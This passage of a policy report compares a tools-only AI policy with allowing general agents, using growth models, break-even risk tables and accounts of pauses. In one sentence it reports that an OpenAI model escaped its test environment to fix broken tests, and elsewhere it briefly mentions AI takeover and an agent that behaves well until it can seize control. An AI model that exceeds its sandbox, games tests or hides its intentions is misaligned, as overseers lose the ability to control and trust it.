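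His argument about speed is harder to answer. If people account for half of the time a process takes, making the rest instantaneous would only double its speed. A rule that limits AI autonomy by keeping people involved would slow biology slightly and software much more. If a cell experiment takes seven days and a scientist takes one day to approve the next, each round takes eight days instead of seven. If a software test takes one minute and the review takes ten, each round takes eleven times as long as the test alone.

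The people involved may also stop contributing much. In "advanced chess", where players consult chess programs, they at first chose most of the moves themselves and later picked from the programs' suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, players' mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

### Mathematics from 2024 to 2026

In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The systems solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal, but people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some took the systems up to three days. A year later, an advanced version of DeepMind's general model, Gemini, solved five of the six new problems, enough for a gold medal, working in plain English within the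 students' time limit.

By 2026, general models were doing research. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when polynomial formulas can be reversed (Smithsonian magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). This is the clearest evidence in favor of general systems, because Fable 5 was an ordinary product that people also used for office work.

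In August, Anthropic reported that an employee had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that says where certain "zeros" of a function lie. Claude did not prove it then, but raised the proven minimum share of these zeros that lie where the hypothesis says from 41.6% to 67.2%. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), saw this as interesting research and not just the solution to a problem someone had fed in. AlphaProof, by contrast, tried to prove the exact statements it received.

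OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in October. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. Most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion", as quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026).

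On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He had started from two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. But he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). A week before the release, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected a proof in about 2035.

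These results show that a general system can excel at mathematics, but not that a specialist would have done worse. Nobody has announced a mathematics-only system trained with the resources of a leading general model in 2026, and AlphaProof was itself partly built from a general language model. The Riemann proof combines ideas from several areas of mathematics and none from outside it, so a system that knew all of mathematics and nothing about accounting might have found it too. A tools-only policy could allow such a system.

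Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". A computer can check a proof in hours, but testing a drug target takes years. General systems may therefore improve more slowly in biology, where specialist tools have the advantage of data scientists have already collected.

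### General agents that use narrow tools

The Riemann proof also depended on a narrow tool, Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Alpöge released the proof in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checkers had accepted it.

Goldfeder and colleagues explain why such a check matters so much. They object that a language model's errors accumulate as its output gets longer. If each step has a chance e of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance that n steps are all right is

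(1 − e)^n

The Riemann proof has about 17 million lines. With one error per million lines, the chance that it has no errors would be about one in 24 million. Lean improves those odds by rejecting faulty lines, which Claude can then correct.

Scientific agents can benefit from specialised software in the same way. *Tool Use and "AI Scientists"*, a blog post by a developer at the chemistry-software company Rowan, gives the example of simulating a drug molecule attached to a protein. The agent has to add missing hydrogen atoms, choose equations for the forces between atoms and decide how long to run the simulation. Today's models can usually work this out, but they waste time and computing power on trial and error. In a project with ten such steps, an agent that gets each one right 90% of the time will finish without a mistake only 35% of the time. If reliable tools raise its accuracy on each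 step to 99%, it will succeed 90% of the time.

Tools can also correct an agent's mistakes. An agent may be convinced that a molecule fits into a protein's pocket, but a docking program, which models the shapes in three dimensions, can show that it is too big. Tools are cheaper too. The developer reports that Claude can predict NMR spectra, which chemists use to identify molecules, about as accurately as two standard commercial programs, but expects newer specialised models to beat it easily and at lower cost. The developer admits to being biased, since Rowan makes such tools, and offers no measured comparison.

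If this is right, the advantages of specialist tools would do little to reduce the loss from banning agents. Better narrow tools would make human scientists more productive under a tools-only policy, but agents could use the same tools. The loss depends on how much more an agent can do with them than a person can.

### How companies restrict domains now

AI companies already restrict what general systems can do in some fields. Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its general model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so K3.1 Pro kept about five-sixths of the improvement.

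This is only one test, and hacking overlaps with ordinary programming more than a field like virology does. But it suggests that filtering the training data is a weak way to keep a general model from becoming skilled in a field, and that much of a system's skill in one field can come from what it learns in others. If that is true of the sciences, a tool trained only on its own field would lose some ability.

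Anthropic restricts access instead. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two versions of a single underlying model that Anthropic released in November 2026. Fable 5.2 is available to everyone but has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos 5.2.

A bookkeeper can therefore use a general agent straight away, while a biologist may have to apply for full access. A tools-only policy would keep AI for biology but take away the bookkeeper's agent. The restrictions differ because Anthropic's safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing dangerous knowledge, while Tegmark and Aguirre mainly fear systems that escape human control. A government worried about both dangers might restrict both AI for biology and general agents, and both restrictions would hold back medical research.

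### What intermediate rules would keep

Several rules fall between a strict tools-only policy and no restriction on agents.

| Rule | What science keeps | What ordinary work keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tools only | Specialised prediction and search | Very little |
| General systems may answer but not act | Also ideas, proofs, designs and reading across fields | Advice and drafting |
| Agents may act, but only in one field each | Automated experiments within a field | Driverless cars and similar systems, if the rule allows their fields |
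| General agents may work only in research | Nearly everything | Very little |
| General agents may do anything except dangerous biology and hacking | Nearly everything, but some biologists must apply | Nearly everything |

An answer-only rule would keep much of what general systems have added to science. The loss would come in work that involves thousands of small actions. According to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean version of the proof has 175,187 files. At one minute per file, a person would need about 2,900 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work, to run each file through the checker and report the result. Lawmakers could avoid this by letting systems run programs that affect nothing outside the computer.

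The rule might not last. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses promoting language models as tools while restricting agents, but predicts that people will build agents anyway. Powerful answer-only systems would then make those agents more capable from the start. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training systems on harder problems makes them behave more like agents, whatever their developers intend. It cites OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix some broken tests.

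Licensing agents only for research would keep more of the scientific benefit. In the earlier example based on Benjamin Jones's model, agents raised the maximum speed-up of research from 2.25-fold to ninefold. With diminishing returns, that would raise the gain in income after 20 years from 5% to 18% if research contributes 0.4 percentage points to annual growth, and from 14% to 52% if it contributes 1 percentage point. People would still lose the gains from using agents in ordinary offices.

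The value of a research licence for agents would depend heavily on what counts as research. Agents could save the most time in drug trials by negotiating with hospitals and enrolling patients, which is office work, so a licence that covered only laboratories would lose most of that saving. The licence would also have to specify whether agents may do AI research. Allowing this would permit the self-reinforcing progress that Tegmark and Aguirre want to prevent, but otherwise the agents curing diseases would improve only as fast as human researchers could improve them.

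## How much risk reduction would justify the loss?

Under each of these rules, people give up some benefits of AI to lower the chance of catastrophe. The *break-even risk* is the added probability of catastrophe that would exactly cancel the benefits of general agents. If it is 3 percentage points, people are better off with the tools-only policy when agents would add 5 points of risk, and with agents when they would add only 1.

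Only the added risk from general agents counts, because a tools-only world would not be safe either. Charles Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, imagines somebody using AI to design a virus that is deadlier than Ebola and causes no symptoms for three months. A narrow biology tool might help with much of that work. A ban on general agents can also fail if a company or government builds them in secret. If the chance of catastrophe is 12% with general agents and 5% under a tools-only policy (2 points from misused tools and 3 from a failed ban), the policy removes 7 points of risk, not 12.

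### A first estimate from the RAND figures

RAND's comparison assumed that agents are safe, so it measures the benefit that their added risk would have to outweigh to justify confining AI to tools. For the least cautious planner in the study, with risk aversion (γ) of 0.5, Tool World would need 23% more output to be as good as Agent World. The calculation that follows is this report's, not RAND's.

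At γ = 0.5, the value of output rises with its square root. If a catastrophe leaves nothing, agents break even when

1 − p = 1.23^(−0.5) ≈ 0.90

so the break-even risk p is about 10%.

That figure covers only the years to 2045. If Sytsma assumes the growth gap lasts forever, his highest threshold rises from 2.8 to 7.7 times GDP. That is roughly 44% of Tool World's total future output, discounted at 8%, and it raises the break-even risk to about 17%.

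The formula stops working once γ reaches 1, because having nothing then counts as infinitely bad and no risk of it is acceptable, however small. In practice, people accept small risks every time they cross a road. At γ = 0.5, the formula undervalues life, making a year of it worth only two years' income. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption per person.

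His method corrects both faults by valuing life separately from income. The last column of the table applies it to the RAND figures.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Extra output Tool World would need | Break-even risk if only output counts | Break-even risk if a year of life is worth six years' consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% | 10% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 21% | no risk acceptable | 3.1% |
| 2 | 18% | no risk acceptable | 2.5% |
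| 5 | 14% | no risk acceptable | 1.7% |
| 10 | 10% | no risk acceptable | 1.1% |

A cruder method gives similar answers. In his 2025 slides, Jones values a life at $10 million, which means a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. Sytsma's thresholds of 1.2 to 2.8 times GDP equal $94,000 to $219,000 per American, so they would justify a 0.9% to 2.2% risk of death.

Counting future generations makes little difference if the ban is permanent, because it multiplies the value of both futures by about the same amount. It makes a large difference if the ban is temporary, because people then lose only a few years of benefits, while extinction would take away all later years too. Suppose a twenty-year ban removes the extinction risk, makes each of those years a tenth less valuable, and leaves later years unchanged. The break-even risk is 10% for someone who counts only those twenty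 years, 2% for someone who counts a century, and 0.2% for someone who counts a thousand years.

### Jones's dilemma

*The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In the simpler of its two models, AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a risk δ (delta) that everyone dies. People choose how long to run it. They should stop when

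value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ δ

The left side is about 6 in the United States today and rises as people get richer, because a rich person has more to lose by dying. With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, the right side is 10. People should therefore run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

| Risk aversion (γ) | How long to run the AI | Consumption multiplies by | Total risk of extinction |
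|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side falls to 5, which is below 6, so people should never switch the AI on at any of these values of γ. Jones says he made up both risk figures, but they show how much the answer can depend on a number nobody knows.

γ matters because it measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people. Suppose being dead has a value of 0 and an average American's life has a value of 6. At γ = 2, doubling her income raises that value to 6.5 and doubling it again raises it to 6.75, but no income can raise it above 7. At γ = 1, every doubling adds 0.7, without limit, so a very large fortune can justify a very large risk of death. Jones notes that economists mostly prefer values of γ above 1.

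Poorer people should accept more risk, since extra income benefits them more. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 times her consumption. She would accept the 2% yearly risk that the average American refuses. A break-even risk calculated for the United States is therefore probably too low for most of the world.

In the other model, people face a single risk of extinction when they first adopt the AI. Without the AI, incomes grow by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With it, growth is either 10% or so fast that income becomes infinite at once, and the death rate either stays the same or halves. The table gives the largest risk worth taking.

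| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halves | Infinite income | Infinite income, death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

At γ = 2, infinite wealth justifies hardly more risk than 10% growth does. Longer lives justify far more risk because, Jones says, they are "in the same units" as extinction. Escaping cancer and escaping an AI catastrophe both give a person more years of life, and extra years don't lose value the way extra televisions do. In his model, halving the death rate makes the future a third more valuable even if incomes grow no faster, which alone justifies a 25% risk.

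Caring more about the distant future makes the acceptable risk either very low or very high, depending on whether death rates fall. With very little discounting and no change in death rates, the acceptable risk at γ = 3 falls to 0.9%, even for infinite income. If death rates halve, it rises above 90%. Part of that jump comes from assuming that the birth rate stays the same, so longer lives make the population grow faster for ever. With a fixed number of births and no discounting, Jones finds that doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

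### If tools lengthen lives too

Jones compares AI with no AI. Under a tools-only policy, people would still get some of the medical gains, so only the rest would count as a benefit of agents. The next table is this reference's calculation using Jones's second model. It uses the median growth rates from the RAND simulations, 4.6% with agents and 2.0% with tools, and assumes that agents would immediately halve the death rate.

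| What tools do for the death rate | Break-even risk, γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Half as much as agents | 32% | 17% | 15% |
| As much as agents, ten years later | 22% | 7% | 6% |
| As much as agents, at the same time | 18% | 3% | 1% |

At γ = 2 or 3, the medical difference between tools and agents matters much more than the difference in growth. If agents would only bring treatments to patients a couple of years sooner, as in the earlier cancer example, the break-even risk lies between the last two rows. The top row is closer to what Barnett and colleagues hope for, and they think radical life extension requires a much larger economy. A 200-year life expectancy is an ambitious assumption, and the values in the first three rows would be lower without it.

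### Published estimates of the risk

Estimates of the danger run from under 1% to near certainty. Yann LeCun put it below 1% in a 2023 post cited in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). The median in a 2022 survey of AI experts was 10%, according to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses 75% in a worked example of AI development at full speed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, consider disaster almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence.

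These numbers don't all describe the same event. The 75% is an estimate of the chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI if nobody slows down, and losing control would not necessarily kill them. The survey question was about existential disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast is about superintelligence, which some people with low estimates don't expect soon.

Experts also disagree about how well safety research works. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" and argues that the risk depends on how developers train and test their systems. The AI Futures Project replies in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) reports that the safety researcher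 Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months at the current pace. These are all judgements, because there are no past cases from which to measure the risk.

None of these estimates gives the difference in risk between the two policies. If LeCun is right, agents are worth having in almost every row of the tables above. An added risk of 10% is too high if agents mainly raise incomes, but acceptable if they make lives much longer and tools could not. An added risk of 75% exceeds every figure in the comparison of tools and agents.

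### The deaths that waiting would cost

Jones leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom focuses on that option in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths.

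Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately then increases expected lifespan as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the risk would have to be below 33%.

In Bostrom's model, people should wait to launch superintelligence as long as safety research lowers the risk of a failed launch each year by more than their own chance of dying that year, adjusted for the chance that the launch succeeds. These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with no discounting.

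| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of what remains | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

With a 3% discount rate, centuries of extra life count for much less. At a 50% risk, the best wait then becomes 29 years if the risk falls by 1% a year, and people should never launch if it doesn't fall at all.

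The short waits depend partly on the simplifying assumption that people have a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which leaves them 40 years on average. But 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. With the lower figure, the eight-month wait in the table would become several years. Bostrom also counts only people who are alive now. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he wrote, "I would not argue that this is the correct stance", and his earlier work found that even very long delays can be worthwhile for someone who counts future generations. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called the paper's support for rapid development "abhorrent".

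A tools-only policy could weaken the case for hurrying to build AGI. Bostrom accepts that if less advanced AI lengthened lives first, the best launch date might move back by decades, since fewer people would die during the wait. The medical evidence about narrow tools helps show how likely that is. But Bostrom also advises developers to build AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. A tools-only policy would stop them much earlier, before safety researchers had such a system to study.

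### A temporary ban against a permanent one

A permanent ban gives up all later benefits in exchange for removing the risk. A temporary one gives up much less, but it reduces the risk only if people use the time to make agents safer.

Based on the RAND results, a year's delay costs about 0.4 of a year's GDP in lost income at the median, or roughly $31,000 per American. If avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, the delay is justified when it reduces that risk by more than about 0.3 percentage points. Counting the lives lost during the year would raise this threshold by only about 0.75 points, even if agents would immediately prevent every death in the world. Safety research that cut a 20% risk by a tenth in a year, or 2 percentage points, would therefore justify the delay.

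Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates what a well-run delay might achieve, starting from the AI Futures Project's 75% risk. A laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research before resuming development. Its computing power quadruples each year, so after a year's wait it can follow its original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. In his scenario, this cuts the risk to 8%. Customers lose all the value of AI services in the first two years, but only 13% of it over five years.

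The result depends on how much a month of research improves safety, which nobody has measured. Gan wants the laboratory to keep the monthly risk near 1% and to finish no more than a year late, so that a rival can't overtake it. The laboratory can't do both if safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to cover pauses. Its original results showed no worthwhile pauses, but Houlden found some after correcting a coding error.

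People might also learn how dangerous agents are by using them cautiously. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy whose sectors adopt a new technology while society learns about its risks. In the model, adoption should be slow at first and then speed up. In the published version, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. Such a technology could do more damage, so there is more reason to learn about its risks first.

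That is a reason to admit agents to one sector at a time, starting with those where mistakes are easy to undo, such as bookkeeping. People would learn little about agents under a complete ban, because nobody would be using them. But learning by use works only if dangerous agents cause small accidents first, and an agent that behaved well until it could take control would give no such warning.

The timing of gains and harms also favours caution. As Jones argued in 2026, an economy has to automate nearly all its weak links before growth takes off, but an attacker needs to break only one. Conversable Economist quotes his example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals had turned brittle in the cold. In Jones's 2023 model, with γ = 2 and no change in death rates, raising growth from 2% to 4.6% justifies a risk of 2.9% if growth rises at once, but only 1.3%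 if the rise comes after 20 years. Not all of this counts against agents, since a narrow tool for hacking or designing viruses could also break a link.

A permanent ban is also difficult because it must never fail. If it had a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 74% chance of lasting ten years but only a 22% chance of lasting fifty.

### If one country defects

The analysis so far assumes the whole world makes one decision. Sytsma warns that a country with agents could grow far faster than one without them, which could shift the balance of power, but his model includes only one economy. At his median growth rates, two economies that started equal, one with agents and one without, would differ in size by 29% after ten years.

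A country that bans agents while its rival builds them loses the income but still faces much of the danger. Suppose agents would add 10 points of risk wherever they were built, and the break-even risk is 3 points. A national ban is then worthwhile only if the chance that the rival also holds back is more than 30%. If the rival is careless and its agents would add 15 points, while the country's own would still add 10, that chance must exceed 53%.

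Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the prisoner's dilemma to companies, but it fits countries as well. If each country's agents add 5 points of risk for everyone and bring that country benefits worth 6 points, each gains by building, whatever the other does. But if both build, each faces 10 points of risk for benefits worth 6, so both would be better off with a treaty against building. If the benefits were worth only 3 points, each country would do better to hold back even if the other built. Whether the dilemma arises therefore depends partly on the break-even risk, though a government might still build for military advantage.

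In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI down. Anthropic has suggested a joint pause that each side could verify, loosely modelled on nuclear missile treaties. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he doubted the call was genuine.

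How long one country can wait alone depends on its lead. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. That might be enough for Gan's delay, but not for the many years that the AI Futures Project thinks are necessary. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause first, as a sign of good faith, and then negotiate with China. If the talks failed and China raced ahead, he would resume development, but only as fast as needed to keep the lead. A tools-only policy without a treaty would have to end at the same point.

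### Six weeks of restraint

Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. On 30 November 2026 he announced a much smaller delay, in which Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted it.

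Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into better AI. Gould and Bostock calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) that such a wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is nearly as good. Häggström had compared Amodei's plans to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 50 km/h instead of 90. After the announcement, he changed the 50 km/h to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

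By the same arithmetic as for a year's delay, a six-week delay across the whole industry would cost each American about $3,600 and would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by 0.04 percentage points. Anthropic's customers lost much less than that because they kept the agents they already had, which a tools-only policy would also have taken away.
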